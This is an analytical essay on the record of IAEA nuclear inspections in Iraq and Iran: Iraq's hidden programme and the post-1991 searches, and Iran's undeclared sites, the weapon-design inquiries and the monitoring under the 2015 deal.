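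The opposing case relies heavily on Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who ran the enrichment programme. He told inspectors that the Israeli attack was a good catalyst and that the programme could not have gone ahead without it. His account fits Iraq's declaration that its leaders chose enrichment only after the bombing. But Iraqi scientists had already been studying enrichment, and Khidhir Hamza, another senior official, dated the first work related to electromagnetic separation to the 1970s. As an Iraqi official, Jaffar also had an obvious reason to present the programme as a response to an Israeli attack.

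The strike may have both delayed the earliest possible bomb and made Iraq's leaders more determined to get one. Its effect on inspections is clearer. Osirak was a declared reactor, so Iraq would have had to deceive inspectors to make plutonium there. After the strike, according to Albright, Iraq decided to pursue any uninspected work in the utmost secrecy, and most of that work took place at sites inspectors did not visit.

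### The plan to take the inspected fuel

In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the UN imposed an embargo. Iraq's enrichment plants were still years from producing enough uranium for a bomb, but the research reactors at Tuwaitha had highly enriched fuel from France and the Soviet Union, all under safeguards. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the minister responsible for the weapons programmes, ordered his engineers to turn this fuel into a bomb within six months.

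Iraq built a chemical plant at Tuwaitha in a little over three months, inside a shielded building designed for handling radioactive material. The plant could dissolve one or two fuel elements a day. Processing the fresh and lightly used elements would have taken two or three months and yielded up to 22.4 kg of uranium-235. Heavily used fuel, which is harder to process, contained about 10 kg more.

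Inspectors checked the fuel on 19 and 20 November 1990 and found all of it in place. Iraq intended to take it after they left, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. In December the engineers tested their plant with natural uranium. By early January they had removed the end caps from three fuel elements, according to the IAEA, though Albright mentions only one. They had also asked Kamel for permission to start, which the Iraqis say he never gave. Later that month, American-led bombing badly damaged the building.

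Inspectors visited every six months, so the next inspection would have come in about May 1991, by which time Iraq could already have processed the first batch. Inspectors who later studied the programme concluded that Iraq could not have met Kamel's deadline, but several thought it could have finished a bomb between the middle and the end of 1991 if it had solved its remaining problems with the explosive lenses and the neutron source. Routine inspection might therefore have revealed the theft before Iraq had a weapon, if Iraq had let the inspectors in. That prospect seems unlikely to have deterred Kamel, because Iraq was already under an embargo and facing a large hostile army, and detection would have added little to its penalties.

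Iraq attempted, in the ordinary sense of the word, to divert a significant quantity of material from comprehensive safeguards. Its leaders ordered the diversion, and its engineers built and tested the plant and opened some of the fuel. The first batch alone fell just short of the 25 kg threshold for a significant quantity, but the full stock exceeded it. Defenders of the inspection system sometimes argue that no state has attempted such a diversion, and Iraq is strong evidence against that claim. The case is consistent with the narrower claim that no state has completed one, because Iraq never extracted the uranium from the fuel.

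It was the war that stopped the plan, though, and inspectors learned of the plan only in August 1995. Their accounting of the fuel after the war was correct but contained no sign of what Iraq had meant to do with it.

### Searching a defeated country

Security Council Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, required Iraq to give up all nuclear weapons work. The IAEA was to find and remove whatever Iraq had, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was to do the same for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. In *Timeline Iraq*, Jacques Baute (2004), who headed the IAEA's Iraq office, describes conditions that an inspectorate could only dream of, with unconditional access to any person, document or technology. The Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare everything and the IAEA 45 days to draw up a plan for removing it. Most people apparently expected the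 job to take a few months.

Iraq first declared that it had nothing relevant. When the IAEA objected, Iraq listed little more than the nuclear material the agency already knew about.

A team of 35 arrived in mid-May. The Iraqis had moved the used reactor fuel at the height of the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland, and they readily showed the inspectors where. Thorne remembers this as a good omen, while Albright later saw it as a possible sign that Iraq had hoped to continue its plan for the fuel. The rest of Tuwaitha was more obviously suspicious, because someone had stripped the ruined buildings, wrecked some of them further after the air raids and scattered rubble from elsewhere over the traces. At Al Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for one.

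Governments then began to supply much better intelligence. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the team had left. Information also emerged about electromagnetic separation, and veterans of the American wartime programme studied the inspectors' photographs of Al Tarmiya. Together, this evidence showed that the discs were magnets for electromagnetic separation.

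The second team went looking for the equipment in June. At one military camp, guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team then arrived unannounced at another camp near Falluja. While guards argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many with their loads uncovered. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, according to the Federation of American Scientists in *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. On 7 July, with the Security Council threatening further action, Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods.

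In September another team, acting on intelligence, entered two buildings in central Baghdad and found the records of the bomb project. Iraqi officials took most of the papers by force and returned them about six hours later without those on weapon design. The inspectors kept a few, including a progress report on the bomb. When they refused to hand over the papers they had seized, the Iraqis held them in a car park for several days while television crews filmed the standoff.

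Other parts of the programme took years to emerge.

| Part of the programme | When Iraq admitted it | What preceded the admission |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic enrichment | July 1991 | Reconnaissance photographs, then the inspectors' pictures of the convoy |
| Weapon design | October 1991 | Papers that inspectors seized after an intelligence tip |
| Sources of foreign help with centrifuges | October 1993 | Procurement information from another government and two months of high-level talks |
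| Laser enrichment research | September 1994 | Information from another government, then several days of Iraqi denials |
| The plan to use reactor fuel, and the centrifuge headquarters at Rashdiya | August 1995 | Hussein Kamel's defection |

Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq expected him to talk, so it made new declarations and led inspectors to documents at a farm that it said belonged to his family. According to Albright, the haul included more than 500,000 pages, 17 tonnes of special steel and enough carbon fibre for over a thousand centrifuges. Iraqi officials blamed Kamel alone for hiding it.

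Baute maintains that inspectors had broadly uncovered the programme well before then. He is right about electromagnetic separation and the existence of the bomb project. But the centrifuge group, which was probably Iraq's best long-term hope of making bomb material, had kept its headquarters secret for four years. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere and visited the site in the summer of 1991, but they did not know what it was, and the Iraqis had cleared and cleaned it so well that they saw no sign of continuing work.

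Physical disarmament went faster than the investigation. Inspectors had supervised most of the destruction by the end of 1992. It eventually included more than 50,000 square metres of buildings and 1,900 pieces of equipment. The last of the highly enriched fuel left Iraq in February 1994.

### Monitoring, spying and the end of access

The IAEA also had to make sure that Iraq did not restart its programme. From August 1994 it kept inspectors in Baghdad permanently, and by October 1997 they had carried out more than 1,000 monitoring inspections, most of them without notice. Cameras monitored key plants and sent pictures by satellite to Vienna. Twice a year, inspectors sampled Iraq's main rivers and lakes, using instruments sensitive enough to detect radioactive isotopes from ordinary medical use. The inspectors found no sign of forbidden work.

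The agency acknowledged that this system could not guarantee to detect weapon design on a computer or a small set of centrifuges, and that it would face serious difficulty if Iraq bought ready-made bomb material abroad. Albright nonetheless calls it the most stringent nuclear inspection programme ever carried out and a powerful deterrent. Baute agrees that it discouraged anything on a significant scale, but accepts that deterrence is hard to measure. Sanctions were also depriving Iraqi industry of parts and money, so nobody can say how much of the restraint came from inspectors.

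Inspectors' access depended on politics. In October 1997 Iraq ordered the American members of UNSCOM to leave, and IAEA inspectors were away for about three weeks. After returning, they carried out more than 40 inspections to restore monitoring. The agency thought it highly unlikely that Iraq had used their absence for prohibited work, as the United Nations reported in *IAEA Calls It 'Highly Unlikely' That Iraq Engaged in Proscribed Activities* (1997).

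Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, with some reason. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the UN's knowledge. Coe and Vaynman's theory describes this danger. The report concerned UNSCOM, but the IAEA relied on UNSCOM for transport and other support, so the nuclear inspectors could not easily stay out of its disputes.

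The IAEA's inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, when UNSCOM withdrew ahead of American and British air strikes. According to a later IAEA account, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the agency considered by then that it had dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme. Inspectors still returned for routine checks on the low-enriched and natural uranium under seal, but those visits had the same narrow purpose as the inspections before 1991.

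For almost four years, outsiders had to rely on satellite images, defectors and reports of suspicious purchases, which could not show whether a rebuilt factory was making centrifuges. Even Albright, who knew the programme well, wrote in the October 2002 revision of his report that the absence of inspectors raised deep concern that Iraq was making steady progress towards a bomb, though he knew of no evidence that it had acquired the material for one.

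### A correct finding that did not stop a war

Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002 under a new resolution, with the United States openly preparing to invade. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, reported the results to the Security Council in a statement the agency published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. His teams had made 218 inspections at 141 sites, 21 of them new. They had driven about 2,000 km in three weeks with radiation detectors and surveyed more than 75 places, including barracks, weapons factories and residential areas. At most sites, Iraq's industry had badly deteriorated since the inspectors' last visits.

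Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. American officials said the tubes were for centrifuges, while Iraq said they were for copying an imported artillery rocket. The tubes' demanding specifications seemed to support the Americans, so inspectors traced their origin. Iraqi engineers had set the original specifications before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and a series of committees changed them when the copies worked poorly. The inspectors checked this account against design papers, purchase records, committee minutes and interviews. They concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

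Several governments had also given the agency documents describing a sale of uranium by Niger to Iraq. Inspectors compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government and found that they were not authentic. The inspectors had nearly finished investigating a third suspicion, about magnets, but none of the magnets Iraq had declared could be used directly in a centrifuge bearing.

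ElBaradei reported "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme", but he still wanted more time. In January he had asked for a few more months, which he called "a valuable investment in peace" (UN News, 2003). The inspectors had to leave in mid-March, and the invasion began on 20 March.

The United States and its allies then sent their own investigators, the Iraq Survey Group. Its first leader was David Kay, who had led the IAEA team that chased the convoy in 1991. He resigned in January 2004 and admitted that "we were all wrong", a remark that Newsweek thought unfair to the UN inspectors. In its final report that autumn, the group concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. It found no concerted effort to restart the programme, but thought Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

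Baute blames the disbelief partly on poor publicity. The IAEA had described Iraq's disarmament in technical reports that few people read, while the press covered UNSCOM's confrontations. By 2002 many of the officials in national capitals who had followed the work had changed jobs. The agency's history must also have hurt it, because inspectors had found nothing wrong at Tuwaitha in 1990 either. The 2003 finding rested on stronger evidence, since inspectors could by then go anywhere and had a decade of Iraqi records to compare with what they saw, whereas in 1990 they had checked the declared parts of one site. But a sceptic could easily treat the two findings as equivalent.

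Better publicity for the inspectors' findings might not have prevented the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides historians into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration invaded mainly out of fear of Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and the other that it invaded mainly to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second school is right, no finding about centrifuges could have changed the decision to invade.

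### Why Iraq could not prove its innocence

In October 1997 the IAEA reported that it had a "technically coherent picture" of Iraq's old programme and saw no significant conflict between it and Iraq's declarations. It also warned that a search of a whole country could never rule out small, easily hidden items or an undiscovered duplicate plant. It told the Security Council that how much uncertainty to accept was a political judgement. Governments could therefore read the same report as reassurance or as an admission of failure, depending on whether they were willing to accept a small risk.

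Iraq made its position much worse in the summer of 1991, when it secretly destroyed equipment and documents to keep them from inspectors and so lost much of the evidence that it had disarmed. Years later, inspectors had to dig in the desert to check its account. At two sites near Lake Tharthar, they found buried enrichment parts in roughly the numbers and types that Iraq had declared. At Tuwaitha they found much less than they expected until Iraqi officials widened the search, and elsewhere they dug up a few parts that Iraq had never declared. A missing machine might have been destroyed and buried or might still be in working order in storage, and even an honest official might not know which.

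Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that Iraq's leaders had no good option, because new admissions were unlikely to get the sanctions lifted and continued denial kept them in place. Each late disclosure showed that earlier declarations had been false and gave other governments another reason to suspect that Iraq was still hiding something.

The leaders also had trouble controlling their own officials. In August 1995 Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation with the inspectors, but Iraqi officials went on behaving as if they had something to hide, according to the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar with Braut-Hegghammer. The inspectors' records describe an example from 1997, when Iraqi officials told them that the intelligence service had played no part in secret purchases. When shown documents proving otherwise, the officials said its role had been so small that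 they had forgotten it.

Inspectors could not tell whether officials were lying on orders, protecting themselves or acting from habit. Braut-Hegghammer's account therefore weakens the common assumption that an innocent state can clear itself by cooperating. Cooperation helps most when a government has kept good records and its subordinates obey. Iraq had destroyed many of the records and spent years training its people to deceive.

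### Reforms after 1991

The discovery of the secret programme led the IAEA to change inspections elsewhere, partly through a reform effort called Programme 93+2. Three of the changes relate directly to what had gone wrong in Iraq.

Inspectors adopted environmental sampling, in which they wipe surfaces in and around a building and a laboratory checks the samples for particles of uranium or plutonium. The isotopes in those particles show what someone has done with the material. Enrichment leaves uranium with an unnatural share of uranium-235, so a few particles can contradict a claim that a workshop makes transformers. Baute credits swipe samples with helping to expose the Iraqi programme and considers them one of the most effective tools inspectors have, though they work only if someone takes them in the right building.

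The agency also began to use national intelligence and, from the end of 1999, high-resolution commercial satellite images. Intelligence had led the 1991 teams to the magnets and the documents, and Baute says that governments shared far more once they trusted the agency to protect it. But intelligence also misled inspectors. After 1991, persistent reports of a secret underground reactor led to several fruitless missions, and governments supplied the false Niger papers. The agency needs outside information, but it also needs enough access and expertise to reject that information when it is wrong.

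The IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. Baute believes that its wider access would have allowed inspectors to prevent most of the secret work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings. This is plausible, since those buildings stood next to ones that inspectors already visited. He is less convincing about the programme as a whole, because Iraq could have left Al Tarmiya and Rashdiya out of its declarations, and inspectors would then have needed a reason to ask to visit them. Iraq could also have refused to sign the protocol, which is voluntary.

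### What one country can show

Iraq ran a billion-dollar bomb programme under the old inspections without being detected. This case does not show how often other states tried to do the same, or whether the reformed system would have caught Iraq. The 2003 result is good evidence that inspectors can reach the right answer about a whole country, but the inspectors in Iraq had advantages that few others have had. They had studied the same programme since 1991, held most of its technical reports and knew many of its scientists.

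The Security Council could demand that inspectors have access to every building and document because Iraq had just lost a war, and it could threaten more force when Iraq refused. An ordinary treaty would have to secure similar rights from governments that can say no. Even with these powers, the search was slow. By October 1997 the IAEA had sent 29 missions, made more than 500 inspections of facilities outside the monitoring programme and used over 5,000 working days, and it had still needed a defection to learn about the plan for the reactor fuel.

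## Iran: hidden sites and how they were found

Iran has never had to give inspectors the unrestricted access that Iraq gave after losing a war. The IAEA has investigated Iran for more than twenty years while the government kept control of the sites, documents and scientists. Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement has been in force since May 1974, but in 2003 Iran admitted that it had been developing centrifuges for 18 years. Young-Stewart (2017), in *How Effective Are IAEA Safeguards?*, concludes that inspectors missed this work for over a decade and did much better from 2003, when they had leads from governments and published reports.

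Keeping quiet about a site was illegal in only some of these cases.

| Site | When work began | How it came to light | Enriched uranium made there by then | What Iran had to declare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge research in Tehran | 1985 | IAEA inspectors, during 2003, following outside reports | Yes, to 1.2% | The uranium it used and the test workshop |
| Natanz enrichment plants | Between 1997 and 2002 | An exiled opposition group, August 2002 | No | Nothing until 180 days before uranium arrived |
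| Arak heavy-water plant | Research in the 1980s | The same group, August 2002 | No | Nothing |
| Fordow enrichment plant | Disputed: between 2002 and 2007 | Western intelligence agencies, public in September 2009 | No | The plant, once Iran had decided to build it. Iran disagreed |

### Natanz and Arak

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked Iran about them the next month, but his visit was delayed from October to February 2003. At Natanz he saw a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, with over 100 casings in place, and a site where Iran planned to install more than 50,000. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a report to the Board that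 June, sets out what Iran should have declared and when.

Iran's arrangements with the agency still contained the old 180-day rule, so it could lawfully build the large plant in secret. It is less clear whether it could lawfully keep the pilot plant secret for as long as it did. Iran first fed uranium gas into a centrifuge there on 25 June 2003, which would put the deadline for declaring the plant in late December 2002, about two months before Iran declared it. The IAEA did not list the timing of the declaration among Iran's failures. Iran had by then accepted the stricter rule of 1992.

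The Arak plant was to make heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Heavy water is not nuclear material, so the safeguards agreement did not cover the plant. In May 2003 Iran said it would also build a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor there to make medical and industrial isotopes. Such a reactor would produce plutonium as well.

### The unreported uranium

Iran's clearest breach was importing about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds in 1991 without reporting them to the IAEA. More than half was uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. The IAEA learned of the shipment from the supplier country, which confirmed it only after repeated enquiries.

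Iran replied that it had no duty to report the import because the total was below one "effective kilogram", a unit that weights uranium by its enrichment. One effective kilogram equals about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and Iran's shipment was indeed smaller, at about 0.13 of a unit. But the threshold appears in an article about giving notice before a large import. A separate article requires a state to report all uranium pure enough for enrichment or fuel, however small the amount. The agency's reading is much stronger, because Iran's would let a state import several tonnes at a time without ever reporting them.

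### Fordow

Fordow is an enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Western intelligence agencies found it (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*). On 21 September 2009, probably after learning that the site had been discovered, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced the discovery. Inspectors visited in October and found construction well advanced but no centrifuges.

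Iran said the project began in 2007. But the IAEA had satellite images of construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Albright and colleagues write that the plant began as part of Iran's weapon programme and was intended to enrich low-enriched uranium from Natanz to weapon grade.

The legal dispute was over which notice rule applied. In March 2007 Iran had announced that it was going back to the 180-day rule, under which it did not yet have to declare an empty plant. The IAEA holds that a state cannot change the arrangement on its own, which would make the declaration years late.

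Fordow was a weak test of the Additional Protocol. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, mostly between the two periods of construction visible in satellite images. As far as is known, nobody gave inspectors a reason to ask about the site during that time.

### How inspectors rebuilt the record

Inspectors could not search Iran the way they had searched Iraq. Instead, they compared Iran's statements with physical evidence, and Iran changed its statements when the two conflicted. The IAEA's November 2003 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, describes this process.

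Iran said at first that it had never used the imported uranium gas. Inspectors then noticed that one small cylinder was lighter than Iran had declared. Iran said that 1.9 kg had escaped through leaking valves. The agency's centrifuge specialists didn't believe this, and they also doubted that anyone could have developed the Natanz machines without running gas through one. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, between 1999 and 2002. That made the workshop an enrichment facility, so Iran should have declared it. Iran had no detailed accounts of the tests, but the man who had led the research until 2001 gave inspectors his personal notebooks.

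The workshop itself was harder to examine. In March 2003 Iranian officials kept inspectors out of one building, saying nobody had the keys. Iran held that it had to allow such visits only under the Additional Protocol, which it had not yet accepted. Inspectors saw the whole site in May but could not take swipe samples until August, and by then Iran had extensively rebuilt it. The swipes still picked up particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declarations. Swipes from the Natanz pilot plant, taken before Iran had put any uranium into it, also contained highly enriched particles.

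Iran said the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts, which contradicted its earlier claim that it had developed the machines alone from published information. It now said it had received drawings through a foreign intermediary in about 1987 and about 2,000 components from abroad. In 2005 the agency compared the particles with parts from Pakistan, and the results mostly supported Iran's explanation. The samples therefore exposed a foreign supply network and Iran's false account of how it had developed the centrifuges, but they were not evidence that Iran had made bomb-grade uranium.

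The network belonged to A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology to several countries. American intelligence had penetrated it but told the IAEA nothing for years, according to *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

Iran also cheated inside the inspected part of its programme. In the late 1970s it obtained a safeguards exemption for 50 kg of depleted uranium dioxide, and it later told the agency that 13.1 kg of this had been lost during fuel experiments. Some loss is normal, so the claim looked ordinary. In fact Iran had made about 7 kg of the "lost" material into targets and irradiated them in the Tehran research reactor, which inspectors visited. It then separated a small amount of plutonium from 3 kg of the targets. Iran used other "lost" uranium to practise making centrifuge feed, and admitted part of that work only after inspectors'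 analysis of waste contradicted its account.

Attempted purchases also gave inspectors clues. Iran's drawings of the Arak reactor showed no hot cells, the shielded rooms in which operators handle radioactive material by remote control. But published reports described Iranian attempts to buy manipulators and leaded windows for such rooms. When inspectors raised these reports, Iran acknowledged that it planned to build hot cells. Inspectors did not confirm every published report. After reports of enrichment at an industrial complex in western Tehran, they visited three locations there and saw no sign of it.

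By November 2003 Iran had also admitted to enriching small amounts of uranium with lasers. The IAEA reported that Iran had concealed many aspects of its work until October, but that it had so far found no evidence linking the hidden activities to a weapon programme. Iran said it had kept the work secret because it feared sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Slapped for Clandestine Nuclear Activities*, the CIA said in a report that month that it doubted even more intrusive inspections would contain the programme, because Iran could use its enrichment technology in secret.

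The Board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and did not report it to the Security Council until February 2006. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran for much of that time and won partial suspensions of enrichment. Young-Stewart credits the inspections with giving them enough warning to negotiate, but thinks the delay in reporting Iran did lasting damage. But Iran responded to the referral by ceasing to apply the Additional Protocol the same month. The Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran between 2006 and 2010.

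### The weapon-design inquiry

Foreign governments gave the IAEA documents suggesting that Iran had worked on the bomb itself. In November 2011 the agency published an annex covering 12 areas of such work, from buying equipment to fitting a warhead on a missile. It judged the information "overall, credible" because several independent sources agreed on technical details, names and dates.

Young-Stewart points out that inspectors had weak powers to pursue work with no link to nuclear material. The best example is Parchin, a military complex where Iran had allegedly installed a steel chamber in 2000 for testing explosives. The IAEA asked to visit in February 2012 and had to wait until September 2015. Meanwhile, satellite images showed Iran covering the main building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground around them.

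When ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, finally entered the building, the chamber was gone. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but samples contained no trace of them. The samples did contain two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to prove that anyone had used nuclear material there. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's explanation and that the alterations had seriously undermined its ability to check.

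Amano reported the results in the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (December 2015). The agency thought that Iran had done coordinated work relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Iran had developed fast detonators and a system for setting off explosives at many points at once, though both also have other uses. It had also modelled a nuclear device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, but the calculations were incomplete. The agency had no credible sign of weapon work after 2009, and judged that the earlier work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some skills.

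Iran denied ever having a coordinated weapon programme. It said the detonators were meant to prevent accidents and listed explosions that had prompted the work, but the first five did not fit the dates or the project. A foreign weapons specialist was in Iran from 1996 to 2001, and Iran said this person had been helping to make tiny industrial diamonds. The Board closed the file that month, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was about to take effect.

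### The archive and the four locations

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took a large archive of documents on Iran's past weapon work, and Israel passed material from it to the IAEA. The agency had earlier closed its file on that work, but in 2019 it began to question Iran about four places. It visited three of them using its access rights under the Additional Protocol, which Iran was again applying at the time under the 2015 deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors found uranium particles altered by human processing at all three.

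| Location | What the IAEA thinks happened there | What inspectors found | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian, Tehran | Work in 2003 on neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb | Nothing in 2004, after Iran had razed the site and removed the rubble | The city took the land for a road |
| Varamin | A pilot plant for processing uranium, 1999–2003 | Uranium particles, 2020 | Extraction of sodium sulphate; later, sabotage |
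| "Marivan" | Large explosive tests in 2003 | Uranium particles, 2020 | A mine and a place to destroy old munitions |
| Turquzabad, Tehran | Storage of equipment or material from the old programme, 2009–2018 | Uranium particles, 2019 | An ordinary warehouse area; later, sabotage |

Iran had cleaned or altered all four sites, and satellite images showed containers moving in and out of Turquzabad. Environmental sampling still found traces at three of the four, which is good evidence of its value. It failed at Lavisan-Shian because Iran had removed everything that could be sampled and refused to let inspectors see the rubble.

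In November 2024 the Board asked for a full account, and the agency delivered it on 31 May 2025. The agency concluded that three of the locations had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s, as quoted in Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). According to a summary by Albright and colleagues, who are critics of Iran, at least twice in 2003 Iran drilled natural uranium for neutron sources, put the sources into scaled-down implosion devices and set them off. They also report that Iran carried out four tests of full-scale hemispherical explosive systems at "Marivan" and obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions that inspectors were planning to ask.

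If this is right, the 2015 assessment was too mild, because exploding test devices goes well beyond feasibility studies. The agency also changed its mind about a possible discrepancy of several kilograms of natural uranium, which inspectors had found at a Tehran laboratory in 2011. In 2014 it decided that measurement error could explain the discrepancy, but by 2025 it thought that about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal from that laboratory had supplied the neutron sources, and it could not say where the rest was. Ten kilograms is a thousandth of a significant quantity of natural uranium. Accounting designed to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of material is poorly suited to detecting the small amounts that weapon designers need for experiments.

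Iran objected mainly to the source of the evidence. In its formal reply, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), it argued that the IAEA had relied on unverified documents from Israel, an enemy that had sabotaged Iran's plants and assassinated its scientists. It also complained that the agency had reopened matters the Board had closed in 2015 and had made some new claims without first putting them to Iran. It said its security services had found clues that saboteurs had contaminated the sites. A year earlier, according to the state news agency IRNA (2024), Iran had insisted that there had never been any location to declare.

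Iran's objection deserves some weight, because governments had given inspectors forged papers about Iraq and Israel wanted the IAEA to condemn Iran. But the agency's own inspectors collected the uranium particles, at places the archive had led them to. Sabotage could explain this only if someone had planted uranium at several sites, and Iran has not produced evidence of that which persuaded the agency. Iran's objection is stronger against the claim that the work was for a bomb, because that claim depends more on the documents.

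### The finding of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time. Its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), cites Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities, and states that the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports that 19 of the 35 members voted for the resolution, China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it, and 11 abstained.

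The finding concerned work mostly more than twenty years old. Diplomats said sending the case to the Security Council would require a second resolution, as in 2006, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the finding.

Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on the day of the vote. In November 2026 it had still not let inspectors see the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported that the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

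### Why the organised effort stopped in 2003

American intelligence agencies concluded in a 2007 estimate that Iran had halted its weapon programme in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of its secret nuclear work. If so, detection helped stop the programme, even though someone other than the inspectors made the first discovery.

The rival explanation is the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. It put an American army on Iran's western border to remove a government accused of hiding weapons, so Iran had more to fear from being caught. It also removed Saddam Hussein, who had fought Iran for eight years and had tried to build a nuclear bomb, which gave Iran one less reason to want its own.

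The timing suggests that Iran halted its weapon project because of exposure, slightly more than because it feared invasion. On 12 September 2003 the IAEA Board gave Iran until the end of October to remedy its failures. Iran promised full disclosure on 21 October, and the weapon project halted late that year. According to information the IAEA received, staff recorded their work and cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces. They had good reason to do this if they expected inspectors to take samples, but little if they feared only an invasion. Iran gave up the work it could not explain as civilian and tried to keep the rest. It started its first centrifuge at Natanz two months after Baghdad fell, and suspended enrichment only in November, after the Board's deadline.

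This evidence shows more about how Iran stopped than why. Iran denies that the programme existed, so it has never officially given a reason for ending it. The two explanations are also compatible, because exposure made inspectors more likely to find the weapon work and the invasion made the possible punishment much worse. The publicity of August 2002 was evidently not enough by itself to stop the work, since Iran was still testing explosives and neutron sources in 2003.

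Iran kept part of its weapon programme. Albright and colleagues argue that the weapon effort continued, smaller and better disguised, and that work on Fordow went on in secret. The IAEA agrees that some activities continued, but not as a coordinated effort. Iran also stored equipment or nuclear material from the old programme at Turquzabad for years, and the agency does not know where it went after 2018.

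## Iran: the close monitoring of the 2015 deal and its loss

Ordinary inspections had missed Iran's early centrifuge work for years, so the nuclear deal of July 2015 added checks designed specifically for Iran. Iran made the deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union in exchange for sanctions relief. The deal took effect on 16 January 2016. The checks worked well for more than three years, but the political bargain behind them collapsed. By November 2026 the IAEA did not know where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was.

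### A ceiling on the material

Unlike an ordinary safeguards agreement, the deal limited how much uranium Iran could enrich, and how far. Under *Annex I*, published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it as uranium hexafluoride, both for 15 years. About a third of that weight is fluorine, so the permitted stock contained only about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, well below the IAEA's 25 kg threshold for one bomb. If Iran had expelled the inspectors, it would have had to enrich a good deal of natural uranium before it could make a weapon, which would have given other governments time to react.

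Iran also agreed to run no more than 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz, all of its oldest type, and to stop enriching at Fordow. It promised to fill the core vessel of its unfinished Arak reactor with concrete, and not to separate plutonium or make uranium metal for 15 years. By January 2016 it had disposed of 98% of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, about two-thirds of the total, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group.

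### Counting uranium and centrifuges before they reach a plant

Negotiators had to plan for the possibility that Iran would build another secret enrichment plant like Fordow. Such a plant would need uranium and centrifuges, so the deal let inspectors count both early in the supply chain, where Iran would have had to divert them.

Mills turn mined ore into a powder called uranium ore concentrate. Under the 2015 deal, inspectors were to follow all of Iran's concentrate to the conversion plant at Isfahan for 25 years. Under ordinary safeguards, full accounting starts only when the uranium is pure enough for fuel or enrichment.

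Inspectors also counted and numbered every centrifuge rotor tube and every bellows, a flexible joint between sections of the rotor. Iran had to declare the machines that made these parts, and the IAEA could monitor those machines for 20 years. The method depended on a complete first list, because inspectors would not notice if a rotor that Iran had never declared went missing.

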